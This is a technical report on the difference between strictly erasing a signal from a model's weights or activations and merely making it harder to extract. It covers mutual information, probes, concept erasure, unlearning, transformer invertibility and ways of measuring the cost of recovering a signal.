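# Erasing a learned signal versus making it harder to extract

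## Two ways to put a learned signal out of reach

A machine-learning model can learn unwanted information from its data. A model that turns photographs into numbers may encode a person's gender, and a chatbot may hold a private address, a hazardous recipe or a secret instruction. In this report, the signal is the unwanted information, and a reader is any person, program or other model that tries to recover it. When developers change a model and the signal stops showing, they may have erased it or only made it harder to extract.

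Under strict erasure, whatever remains is statistically independent of the signal, so even a reader with unlimited time and computing power can do no better than guess from prior knowledge. Making the signal harder to extract leaves it recoverable in principle, but some readers need more resources to recover it. These may be computation, labelled examples or further training of the model. A reader may instead need a key, a short piece of extra knowledge that makes a difficult recovery easy.

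*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this difference matters. A hospital shares embeddings of chest X-rays, lists of numbers that a model computes from each image, so that others can train software to detect a collapsed lung. The embeddings can also be used to infer whether a patient has a chest tube, which is a sign of past invasive treatment. The hospital can pass every embedding through an eraser before release. But a participating site could use its own patients' clinical records as labelled examples to train a model that infers which other patients have chest tubes. Strict erasure would prevent this whatever model the site trained, while an eraser that only makes the signal harder to extract might stop a simple model but not a better one.

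### Weights, activations and probes

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the intermediate numbers that each layer computes from an input, so they change with every input. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one list of numbers per token. "Representation" here means either the weights or the activations, whichever the reader searches for the signal.

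The standard tool for searching activations is the probe. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate small classifier to predict a label from the activations at one layer of a network, without changing the network. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. More complex probes add one or two hidden layers. Hewitt, in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, uses "probe family" to mean the set of classifiers an experimenter is willing to choose from.

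A good score from a probe is more informative than a bad one. If a probe predicts the signal well on fresh examples, the signal is in the activations. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a bad score can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough to find it. Hewitt therefore treats a successful extraction as only a lower bound on what a network holds, which a better method may raise.

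### Measuring information in bits

To define "absent" without mentioning any particular probe takes a little information theory. A random variable is a quantity with several possible values and a probability for each. Its entropy, written H, measures in bits how uncertain the value is:

H(S) = − Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), summed over the possible values s.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. Now let someone look at a representation R before guessing S. The uncertainty that remains on average is the conditional entropy H(S|R), and the reduction is the mutual information:

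I(R;S) = H(S) − H(S|R).

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when R and S are independent, so strict erasure means I(R;S) = 0. This condition does not depend on how long it would take to work out S from R. A scrambled message that would take a century of computing to unscramble still has as much mutual information with the original as an unscrambled copy does.

One theorem about mutual information does a great deal of work in this subject. Suppose a program computes T from R alone, perhaps with some fresh random numbers of its own. The data-processing inequality states that

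I(T;S) ≤ I(R;S).

Processing R into T can preserve or destroy information about S but cannot add any, because anyone who has R can compute T from it. So if I(R;S) is zero, no possible probe can extract S from R.

The inequality also applies to the layers of a network, each of which computes its activations from the layer before. Information about the input can only shrink with depth. Alain and Bengio nevertheless found that linear probes did better the deeper they looked. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a linear probe on the raw image got 99 percent of its validation predictions wrong, and a probe on the last block of layers got 31 percent wrong. Even a network with random weights helped: on handwritten digits, its untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8 percent to 2 percent. Those layers had learned nothing, and by the theorem they had added no information. They had only rearranged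 it into a form that a linear probe can use. "Computational convenience matters," Alain and Bengio wrote under a picture of a lion printed next to the same sort of image as a dump of hexadecimal code. (Usable information, a relative of mutual information that counts only what a stated class of readers can extract, puts a number on that convenience.)

### Two coins

A small example shows how strictly erasing a signal differs from making it harder to extract. Let the signal S and a second variable A be independent fair coin flips, each coded as +1 or −1. Suppose a representation first stores (A, S), so any reader can take S directly from the second slot. Replacing the second slot with the product A × S gives R = (A, A × S), which has four equally likely values.

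| A | S | R = (A, A × S) | Product of R's two coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (+1, +1) | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | (+1, −1) | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, −1) | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, +1) | −1 |

The last column equals S in every row, because A × A is always 1. Multiplying the two coordinates therefore always recovers S, so the replacement destroyed no information about S (H(S|R) = 0 and I(R;S) = 1 bit).

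Each coordinate alone, though, carries 0 bits about S. The first is A, which is independent of S by assumption. The second is +1 half the time whether S is +1 or −1. This is the exclusive-or function with ±1 in place of 0 and 1, and *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) treats it as the canonical case of information that is in the whole but in none of its parts.

A linear probe does no better with both coordinates than with one. The two outcomes with S = +1 are (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), which average to (0, 0). The two with S = −1 also average to (0, 0). So whatever the probe's multipliers, its average score in each group is its constant term. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from embeddings, proves that when the group averages are equal, no linear predictor beats a constant guess under any convex loss. A loss is the penalty that training minimises, and it is convex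 if the average penalty for varied predictions is never lower than the penalty for their mean. Replacing the probe's scores in each group with the group's mean therefore cannot raise the expected penalty. Both groups have the same mean here, so the probe gains nothing from using R. Fully trained with the usual logistic loss, it outputs a probability of one half at all four points.

The linear probe is "at chance" only in that narrow sense. Another linear rule, "answer +1 only at (+1, +1)", is right in three outcomes out of four. Training with a convex loss does not produce this rule because (−1, −1) lies far on the wrong side of its boundary, and the penalty for that point outweighs the gain on the other three.

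If we next discard A and keep only T = A × S, T is +1 with probability one half whatever S is. So I(T;S) = 0, and by the data-processing inequality no computation on T can recover S. The essay *How to Throw Away Information* describes the same situation in terms of parity. If we flip two coins, keeping only one of them discards all information about whether their sum is odd or even, but preserves one of the original two bits. T likewise still carries one bit after S is strictly erased.

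Replacing (A, S) with (A, A × S) makes S harder to extract (cost-shifting), because recovering it now takes one multiplication. Keeping only A × S is strict erasure. A trained linear probe outputs one half in both cases, so an auditor who saw only its score could not tell them apart. The same problem arises outside toy examples. He and colleagues point out that after an eraser has equalised the group averages, a fully fitted logistic probe gives every example the same score on the data used to fit the eraser. This chance-level result follows from the construction, so it is no evidence about nonlinear readers or new data.

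The same trick can make recovery take far more work than one multiplication. Take a hundred independent coins and let S be the product of ten of them. All hundred together still determine S, but a reader who misses even one of the ten learns nothing about it. A reader who tries every group of ten has about 17 trillion groups to go through. Someone with a list of the right ten needs only nine multiplications, so the list acts as a key. A reader who knows some algebra can work out the list from slightly more than a hundred labelled examples by solving a system of linear equations modulo 2. The mutual information between the hundred coins and S is 1 bit for all of these readers, but the amount of computation they need to recover S differs enormously.

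Strict erasure can also fail, because A × S is independent of S only as long as A is gone. If somebody kept a copy of A, a reader who obtains it has the pair (A, A × S) again and can recover S. A claim of strict erasure therefore has to specify everything the reader can obtain.

### The current input and the training data

So far R could have been any representation. In a real model, it matters a lot whether R is the activations or the weights, because they hold information about different things. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, describe the weights as a representation of the training set and the activations as a representation of inputs the network has yet to see. Asking what activations reveal therefore normally means asking about the text or image the model is processing, rather than the data it was trained on.

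*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that standard decoder-only transformers, the usual architecture for language models, give different activations for different prompts with probability one over their random starting weights. It also shows that ordinary training preserves this property, and reports billions of comparisons on six models in which no two prompts collided. Exceptions require a deliberate change, such as rounding the numbers or giving two tokens identical embeddings. The activations therefore keep all the information the prompt held about any signal.

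The theorem comes with a recovery program, SIPIT, which works from left to right. An activation depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so once the program has the beginning of the text, it tries candidate next tokens until one reproduces the observed activation, keeps that token and moves on. For a text of T tokens and a vocabulary of V entries, this takes at most T × V trials. But SIPIT needs the activations at every position of a layer. The final position alone also identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. Both cases provide the same information about the prompt, but recovery takes different amounts of computation. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a later study of inversion, also starts from the premise that recovery has a single correct answer and the difficulty lies in computing it efficiently.

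None of this bears on what the model remembers from training. For that, the relevant quantity is the information that the weights w contain about the dataset D, which *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) writes as I(w;D). It ranges from zero, when the weights are constant or pure noise, to a maximum when they memorise the dataset. It is more awkward than its counterpart for activations because we can probe activations on thousands of inputs, some with the signal and some without, but a finished model has just one set of weights. I(w;D) is meaningful only if we imagine other training sets, with and without the fact we care about, and the weights each would have produced.

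The two questions meet when a model answers from memory. Fix a question that does not itself contain or hint at the fact. The training data shape the weights, the weights determine the activations on that question, and the activations determine the answer. Applied twice, the data-processing inequality gives

I(fact; answer) ≤ I(fact; activations) ≤ I(fact; weights).

Answering better than chance shows that a fact is in a model's weights, but failing to answer doesn't limit how much the weights may contain about it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) bases its analysis of forgetting on this difference. Developers can reduce the information in the output to nearly zero by making the decoder, the last stage that turns activations into words, insensitive to the fact. The information in the activations can stay well above zero because it depends only on the layers below the decoder.

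Confusing the two questions can lead a tester to conclude wrongly that a signal is still in the weights, or that it is gone. If the tester puts the supposedly forgotten fact into the prompt and then finds it in the activations, the result confirms the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues but gives no information about the weights. An eraser that cleans the activations at one layer leaves the weights unchanged, so the signal returns when the model runs without the eraser.

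### Names for the same contrast

"Cost-shifting" is a descriptive label with no standard source. Researchers use several other terms for it, depending mainly on what they think limits the reader's ability to extract the signal.

Work on making models forget usually uses the word "suppression" for hiding a signal without erasing it. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers and defines deletion as the complete removal of a class's representations from all layers, and suppression as masking them at the output while they remain in the intermediate layers. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows the distinction in a very small network, where a suppressed score can survive behind an activation threshold and restoring one saved number partly exposes it. The survey *SoK* (2025) sorts methods by their aim into "removal-intended" and "suppression-intended", but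 a removal-intended method may well end in suppression.

Research on erasing concepts from embeddings uses the term "guardedness", which *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) defines as the inability of a specific family of classifiers to predict the concept. A claim of guardedness therefore has to name the family. Cryptographers have made the distinction between erasing a signal and making it harder to extract for the longest time. *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* contrasts Shannon's perfect secrecy, which holds against adversaries with unlimited computing power, with computational secrecy, which holds against limited ones and rests on assumptions about what is hard to compute. Perfect secrecy corresponds to strict erasure, and computational secrecy to making the signal very hard to extract.

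"Unlearning" is the least settled of these words. It commonly covers almost any change after which a model no longer shows certain knowledge. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve it for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training examples, leaving a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without them. They would call other methods suppression if they lower the likelihood of certain outputs, obfuscation if they scramble activations, editing if they overwrite a fact, and refusal if they train the model to decline. Their definition is clear, but meeting it does not guarantee that a fact is erased. If ten other documents in the training set repeat what a deleted article reported, a model could meet the definition perfectly and still state the fact, because a model retrained without the article might state it too.

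## Strict erasure: when no reader could recover the signal

Strict erasure means I(R;S) = 0, which holds exactly when p(s|r) = p(s) for every signal value s and every representation r that can occur.

The counterpart of strict erasure in cryptography is perfect secrecy. A cipher has perfect secrecy if intercepting the encrypted text leaves the probability of every possible message unchanged. This is the same condition as strict erasure, with the message as S and the encrypted text as R. The idea goes back to Claude Shannon, who circulated an internal memorandum on the mathematics of ciphers at Bell Labs in September 1945 (described in the course chapter *Shannon’s Theory of Secrecy Systems*) and published the theory as *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He excluded from his theory invisible ink, which hides the existence of a message, and speech scramblers, which stop only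 listeners who lack the right equipment.

Perfect secrecy needs a lot of randomness because there must be at least as many keys as messages. Given an encrypted text, every message must still be possible, and a different key must turn each one into that text.

### When a little information remains

Nobody can confirm an exact zero from a finite sample, so in practice the best available claim is that I(R;S) is small. A small value still limits every reader, whatever their computing power. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality,

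P(correct guess) ≤ max p(s) + √(½ · ln 2 · I(R;S)).

The first term is the success rate of someone who always guesses the most common value. If R were replaced with the representation of another person chosen at random, no reader could beat that rate. The second term, the square root, limits how much this replacement can change the probability of any event, including a correct guess. If S is a fair coin flip and 0.01 bits remain, the square root is 0.059, so no reader is right more than 55.9 percent of the time.

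This is a limit on average success. A representation that fully reveals the signal for one person in a hundred, and nothing about the other ninety-nine, also carries 0.01 bits. Readers are then right only 50.5 percent of the time overall, but they can always be right about that one person. Small leaks can also add up. If a reader has a hundred representations of the same person, each an independent hint that is right 55.9 percent of the time, a majority vote will be right about 88 percent of the time.

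### A random pad and a short seed

A message of one million independent fair coin flips can be masked with a pad of another million fair coin flips, by flipping every message bit where the pad has a 1. For any message, exactly one pad produces each possible masked string, so all 2^1,000,000 strings are equally likely and the masked string has 0 bits of mutual information with the message. Anyone who holds the pad can flip the bits back, so the erasure is strict for every reader only once every copy of the pad is gone.

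Now replace the pad with a stream that a public program grows from a random seed of 128 bits. Given the masked string, a message is possible only if some seed leads to it, so at most 2^128 messages remain out of 2^1,000,000. The reader's remaining uncertainty is at most 128 bits, and the mutual information is at least

1,000,000 − 128 = 999,872 bits.

It could be slightly higher, because two seeds might produce the same stream. Destroying the seed does not lower it, because the calculation doesn't depend on anyone having the seed.

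Nobody can feasibly read those bits. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 seeds, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them per second would need about eleven trillion years. Whether a shortcut exists depends on the program, and cryptographers can only assume that a good program has none. Even a completed search would leave up to 2^128 candidate messages, with no way to choose between them because this message is random. The 999,872 bits rule out all other messages.

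### Why ordinary text has only one plausible decoding

Most real messages are redundant, in that only a tiny share of all letter strings make sense. This lets a reader recognise the right decoding. Let D be the redundancy per letter, the difference between the information a letter could carry and what it carries in real text. Decoding with a wrong key gives what amounts to random letters, and N random letters look like sensible text with a probability of about 2^(−DN). If the key has H(K) bits of entropy, the expected number of false but sensible decodings is about 2^(H(K) − DN). It falls below one when N exceeds

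H(K) / D,

which Shannon called the unicity distance.

Shannon worked this out in his 1945 memorandum for a simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. There are 26! keys, and he put D at about 0.7 decimal digits, or 2.3 bits, per letter. He got 30 letters because he mistakenly took the logarithm of 26! to be about 20. Whitfield Diffie's preface to the memorandum corrects the logarithm to about 27, which raises the distance to roughly 38 letters.

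For a 128-bit seed, the same formula gives about 55 letters. At 100 letters, the expected number of false decodings is less than one in 10^31. A reader with unlimited computing power would recover a couple of lines of English with near certainty, so only the amount of computation the search requires protects the text. With a true pad, each extra letter adds 4.7 bits of key and only 2.3 bits of redundancy, so the pad never reaches its unicity distance and every text of the right length remains a possible decoding.

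Names, addresses and recipes are redundant in the same way. So if a method scrambles such signals using a fixed amount of secret randomness, only one plausible reading is left once there is enough scrambled material, as with the seed.

### How a network can lose a signal

A network can lose information by sending different inputs to the same output. The ReLU activation function, for example, replaces every negative number with zero, so you can't tell from a single ReLU unit's output how negative its input was. But merging inputs strictly erases a signal only if, among the inputs that produce each output, the signal's values occur in the same proportions as among all inputs. Squaring a number erases its sign in this sense if each number is as likely as its negative, because +3 and −3 both become 9. The ReLU doesn't erase the sign, since a positive output can only come from a positive input.

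Noise can have the same effect. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues studied networks that add Gaussian noise to every hidden unit. Their smallest example is one neuron with four possible inputs, −3, −1 and 1 in one class and 3 in the other. If the inputs are equally likely, a neuron that keeps them apart carries 2 bits. Training can push the outputs for the first class so close together that the noise makes them indistinguishable. The neuron then carries 0.81 bits, enough to identify the class but not to tell the first class's three inputs apart. Gaussian noise alone cannot reduce a leak to exactly zero, because two bell curves with different centres always differ slightly.

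Noise strong enough to hide one signal tends to hide others too. Goldfeld and colleagues trained classifiers of handwritten digits at several noise levels. The classifier made about 50 validation errors both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.1. It made 86 errors at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5.

The simplest way to make a signal unrecoverable is to keep it out of the model. In a standard language model, the activations at one position do not depend on later tokens, so they carry no information about those tokens beyond what the text so far provides. Similarly, if the training data contain neither a fact nor any clue to it, then by the data-processing inequality the weights carry zero bits of information about it.

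### What strict erasure costs

An eraser that throws everything away and outputs random numbers achieves strict erasure, but nobody could use the result. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) works out how much can survive. Let X be the original representation and R the erased one, and measure usefulness by how much R still reveals about X. If I(R;S) = 0, then

I(R;X) ≤ H(X|S).

The eraser takes only X as input, so R adds no information about S once X is known. I(R;X) therefore equals I(R;X,S), the information R carries about X and S together. This is the sum of I(R;S), which is zero, and I(R;X|S), which is at most H(X|S), so I(R;X) is also at most H(X|S).

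The paper assumes that X, R and S each take finitely many values, that X has more possible values than S, and that each value of X occurs with only one value of the signal S, so X fully determines S. The ceiling is then H(X) − H(S), so strictly erasing a balanced yes-or-no signal lowers the ceiling from H(X) by one bit.

An eraser that uses no randomness reaches this ceiling only if every group's values have the same probabilities, in some order. For instance, if each of two groups has two equally likely values, the eraser can pair each value in one group with a value in the other and output only the pair. When the probabilities differ, a random eraser with enough output values can still reach the ceiling, contrary to the conclusion of *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*. This example with two equally common groups shows how.

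| Group | Original value | Share of its group | Erased value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | 50% | z₁ always |
| 1 | x₂ | 50% | z₂ four times in five, otherwise z₃ |
| 2 | x₃ | 90% | z₁ five times in nine, otherwise z₂ |
| 2 | x₄ | 10% | z₃ always |

Both groups now give z₁, z₂ and z₃ with probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 percent, so the erased value carries no information about the group. Anyone who knows the group can work out the original value from the erased one. This meets the condition for reaching the ceiling, which is 0.73 bits here. The paper's method often reuses one group's distribution as the common output, which would keep 0.55 bits in this example.

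The paper also gives bounds for erasers that leak a little, which Calmon and colleagues had proved in 2017. If an eraser must keep at least u bits about X, the smallest possible leak ε(u) satisfies

max(0, u − H(X|S)) ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(S;X) / H(X).

On the left, every bit kept beyond the ceiling leaks at least one bit about the signal. The right side shows what a crude eraser achieves by outputting X some of the time and a blank otherwise.

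In tests on synthetic data with finitely many values, the paper's eraser reached the ceiling when the groups' distributions matched. Two linear erasers, including LEACE, kept more of the original but leaked the signal, while two nonlinear ones hid the signal but lost most of the other information. The paper also tested its eraser on real data, removing gender from word embeddings and religion from OpenAI embeddings of online comments. Here the groups' distributions had to be estimated from samples. The eraser leaked less than its competitors, but the leak was measured with a trained classifier, which can only give a lower bound. Treating the set of values as finite is reasonable for a fixed list of English words, but it is a much bigger assumption for sentences, most of which the eraser will never have seen.

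Counting bits can understate the damage from strict erasure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the patients of the hospital that wants to hide chest tubes in its X-ray embeddings have a tube, and that 90 percent of those with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 10 percent of the others. A detector that sees only strictly erased embeddings has to label the same share of each group "collapsed", or its labels would reveal something about tubes. If that share is 50 percent, it must mislabel at least 40 percent of each group. No other share gives a lower overall error, because moving it closer to one group's true rate moves it further from the other's. The detector can therefore be right no more than 60 percent of the time, while a program that predicted a collapsed lung whenever it found a tube would be right 90 percent of the time.

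### Why ordinary networks seldom erase anything

In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks first gain information about their inputs during training and then lose much of it in a "compression phase". If so, ordinary training would erase some information by itself. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment on a small network with 4,096 possible inputs. They got the same curves with tanh, an activation function that flattens out at −1 and +1, but found no compression with ReLU units.

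The explanation lay in how both teams measured mutual information. To get a finite figure, they sorted each unit's output into bins, 30 of them for tanh, and calculated the mutual information between the input and the bin numbers. As the weights grow, tanh outputs pile up near −1 and +1, so more inputs share a bin. The network itself has no bins, and Saxe and colleagues point out that without noise the true mutual information between a continuous input and a hidden layer is generally infinite. For a finite set of inputs, Goldfeld and colleagues show that it equals the input's entropy, H(X), in networks with functions like tanh, for all weights except a set with probability zero. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, that is 12 bits in every layer throughout training.

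A response to the critique stated that "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", according to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), a later study that avoids the estimation problem by analysing networks whose units take only finitely many values. Goldfeld and colleagues found that the original curves did reflect a real effect, because training pulls inputs of the same class into tight clusters and the binned estimates detected this. In a network without noise, clustering only makes information harder to extract, since a reader needs finer measurements to tell two inputs apart. It destroys information only when noise or rounding blurs the differences.

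Nikolaou and colleagues reached the same conclusion for transformers by proving that different prompts almost surely give different activations. For any two prompts, they treat the squared distance between the final activations as a function of the weights. The parts of a transformer are real-analytic, meaning that near any point a power series describes them exactly, so this function is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw from a continuous distribution almost surely misses it. Some weights separate the two prompts, so the distance is not zero everywhere, and random starting weights almost surely separate them too. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights but almost never flattens a solid region into a thin one, so the result still holds after training.

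The proof assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, a smooth activation function such as GELU, and training steps of moderate size. It also depends on the inputs being text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that individual transformer components, such as normalisation, map different vectors to the same output, and counts language models as invertible only in an "input-restricted sense". Prompts are isolated points in a huge space, so operations that merge many vectors can still keep all the prompts distinct.

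Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions among 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and code, which make about 5 billion pairs. They counted two activation vectors as colliding if they were within a millionth of each other. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was a thousand times further apart than that, and the gap grew with depth. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions in more than 343 billion pairs per model.

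The program SIPIT recovers a prompt token by token, using gradients to choose which candidates to test first. In a test on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the hidden activations of GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took more than an hour. The method tolerates noise in the activations smaller than half the smallest gap between candidate tokens.

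Since the activations identify the prompt, I(R;S) = H(S) for any signal that the prompt determines. This is the maximum possible and the opposite of strict erasure. (Whether the model makes any use of the signal is a separate matter.)

### Rounding and very long prompts

These proofs treat activations as real numbers with unlimited digits, but computers round them. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues stress in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* that a transformer operates on a finite number of bits. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activation at the final position consists of 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each allow at most 2^65,536 combinations of values. A token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 can carry about 17 bits, so beyond about 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible activations, and some prompts must share an activation. Most possible prompts of that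 length are gibberish, however, and the count does not show that any two real documents share one.

The proof that training preserves the separation is also an idealisation. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) notes that it does not cover low-precision training or gradient clipping, which is common. The paper also gives a test for rounding after training. If the activation vectors of the closest two prompts are a distance m apart and each vector has d numbers, rounding cannot merge any prompts as long as its step is smaller than m/√d. For a gap of 0.001 and 4,096 numbers, the step has to be below about 0.000016. Coarser rounding may be harmless, but the test cannot guarantee it.

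Von Strauss tried this on Llama-3 and Qwen models with prompts drawn from 100,000 texts. There were no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models with 4-bit weights, which is consistent with von Strauss's result because rounding the weights gives a slightly different network whose activations can still be precise, while rounding the activations merges nearby values directly.

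Collisions can also happen with finer rounding. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves that the final activations for two sequences that differ only in a repeated last token can get closer as the sequences grow, until ordinary floating-point numbers cannot separate them. In one of its tests, a model has to count the ones in a long row of ones, with and without an extra one at the end. Samples of ordinary text would be unlikely to include such a pair. Once the two final activations round to the same values, a reader who has only those values cannot tell whether the extra one was there, however much computing power they have. If they also had the activations at every other position, they could count the positions.

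A collision between prompts destroys only the information that distinguishes those prompts. Strictly erasing a signal such as the writer's gender would require every possible activation value to come from prompts by men and women in the same proportions as in the whole population. A handful of collisions among thousands of prompts falls far short of that.

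## Measuring the cost of recovery

Few changes to a model achieve strict erasure, so developers usually need to measure how much harder a signal has become to recover. Several exact measures exist, but they can rank the same two representations differently because they measure different things. Some measure only how much a reader gains from the best predictor of a given kind, while others count the labelled examples or computation needed to find that predictor.

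### Usable information

Mutual information measures how much a reader could learn about the signal S by making the best possible use of the representation R. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) restrict the reader to a class V of predictors, such as all linear probes. A predictor assigns a probability to each possible value of S, with or without seeing R. Its penalty is the log loss, −log₂ of the probability it gave the true value. If that probability was one half, the penalty is 1 bit, and if it was a quarter, the penalty is 2 bits.

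H_V(S) is the lowest average log loss that predictors in V can approach without R, and H_V(S|R) is the lowest they can approach with it. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(R → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|R).

For every forecast that a predictor in V can make, V must also contain a predictor that ignores R and always makes that forecast. A linear probe can do this by setting all its weights to zero. Under this condition, usable information is never negative, and it is zero if R and S are independent. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V is smaller but still includes every constant forecast, then H_V(S) = H(S), while H_V(S|R) is at least H(S|R), so usable information cannot exceed mutual information.

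In the two-coin example, R = (A, A × S), and the best a linear probe can do is output one half at all four points. It pays 1 bit with R and 1 bit without it, so for linear readers

I_V(R → S) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

A quadratic reader can also multiply coordinates together. Suppose it computes the score c × R₁ × R₂ and converts it into a probability with the usual logistic formula. The product R₁ × R₂ equals S, so the true value gets a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−c)), and the log loss is log₂(1 + e^(−c)). This is 0.45 bits for c = 1 and 0.01 bits for c = 5, and it approaches zero as c grows. For quadratic readers, then,

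I_V(R → S) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

If we multiply the two coordinates in advance and give a linear reader the product, the usable information rises from 0 bits to 1, although the mutual information was 1 bit all along. The data-processing inequality rules out such a gain for mutual information, but it fails for usable information here because a linear reader can't do the multiplication itself. The inequality still holds for usable information when the processing step followed by any predictor in V is itself a predictor in V, so no linear transformation of (A, A × S) can help a linear reader. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Decrypting it adds no mutual information with the message's topic, but it makes the topic far easier for a language-processing program to predict.

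The class V can also consist of people. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, studied product listings on Etsy and estimated how much information they give about whether an AI shopping agent would select the product. After the release of ChatGPT, the information a language model could use rose by 0.143 bits, over 40 percent of the largest possible increase. A study with human readers of the same listings found little or no change in the information people could use.

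### What a usable-information figure leaves out

To estimate usable information, an experimenter trains the best predictor they can find in V and measures its log loss on new examples. Xu and colleagues prove that, if the log loss is bounded, the estimation error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples, and that richer classes need more examples. Their guarantee assumes that the experimenter finds the best predictor for the data, but Frey and Ethayarajh point out that this isn't assured for large neural networks. If training stops at a worse predictor, the estimate of H_V(S|R) is too high, so the estimate of usable information is too low.

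Usable information, like mutual information, is an average over examples. The value for each example, called pointwise V-information, is found by comparing the log loss on that example with and without R. This value can be negative when R misleads the predictor.

A representation that is nearly useless by itself may still add information that a reader lacks. Hewitt measures this with conditional probing, which trains one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline and the representation together. In Hewitt's illustration, a baseline that uses each word in isolation gives the right part of speech for 75 percent of the words in a sentence. A made-up representation that covers only the words the baseline gets wrong scores 25 percent by itself, but adding it to the baseline raises the score to 100 percent. Similarly, an auditor who tests erased embeddings alone could miss what a reader can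 learn by combining them with medical records.

A more serious gap is that usable information doesn't measure how hard it is to find the best predictor. Suppose the hospital in the X-ray example scrambles all its embeddings with one fixed secret key, and let V be the class of all fast programs. One of those programs contains the key and can unscramble the embeddings. By definition, the usable information is then as high as if the hospital had published the original embeddings, even though an outsider may have no practical way to find that program.

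### A secret list of ten coordinates

The earlier example of a hundred coins shows that a predictor can be much harder to find than to use. The signal S is the product of ten of the coins, and a reader who doesn't know which ten has to work it out from labelled examples, each of which gives the values of all hundred coins and the value of S.

There are 17 trillion possible lists. A wrong list gives the right answer on a random example half the time, so each new example eliminates about half of the wrong lists that remain. After 44 examples, about one wrong list is left on average. After 60, the chance that any wrong list remains is about one in 66,000. A computer that checks a billion lists per second can check them all in just under five hours.

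The same 60 examples allow a much faster search. If the true list is split into two groups of five, the product of the first group times S equals the product of the second group in every example. There are only about 75 million groups of five, so the reader can compute each group's products once, store them in a table that fits in a laptop's memory, and look for two groups that satisfy this equation in all 60 examples.

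With a few more examples, no search is necessary. Write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, so that multiplication becomes addition modulo 2, and let x₁, …, x₁₀₀ be unknowns that equal 1 for coordinates on the list and 0 for the others. An example with coordinates a₁, …, a₁₀₀ and signal b then gives the equation

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₁₀₀x₁₀₀ = b (mod 2).

Gaussian elimination adds equations together to remove one unknown at a time, and it finds the whole list once 100 of the equations are independent. A set of 110 random examples contains 100 independent equations more than 99.9 percent of the time. The method works equally well for a list of fifty coordinates, where there are about 10^29 candidates to search.

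| Reader's method | Labelled examples | Work to find the list |
|---|---|---|
| Already has the list | 0 | None |
| Tries every list | About 60 | Up to 17 trillion candidates |
| Matches half-lists | About 60 | A table of 75 million groups |
| Solves linear equations | About 110 | About a million bit operations |

Standard probe training would probably miss this shortcut. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts methods that use individual examples with statistical-query algorithms, which receive only averages over the data, each correct to within some tolerance. Any statistical-query algorithm that can learn every possible product needs either exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance, because a query with tolerance τ can rule out only about 1/τ² candidates. With a tolerance of 0.001, each query rules out about a million lists, so ruling out 17 trillion takes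 about 17 million queries. Gradient descent on large batches also learns from averages. An auditor could train a large probe for a week, see no progress and conclude that recovering the signal takes a great deal of computation, when a short linear-algebra program would find it from 110 examples.

### Counting labelled examples

When labelled examples are scarce, a natural measure is how quickly a probe learns from them. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) express this in bits by imagining two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in the shortest possible message. They agree in advance on a probe's form, random seed and training procedure.

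Alice sends Bob a small first block of labels uncompressed, which takes log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block. Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block, using −log₂ p bits for a label the probe gave probability p. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total number of bits is the online description length, which is shorter when the probe needs fewer examples to predict well.

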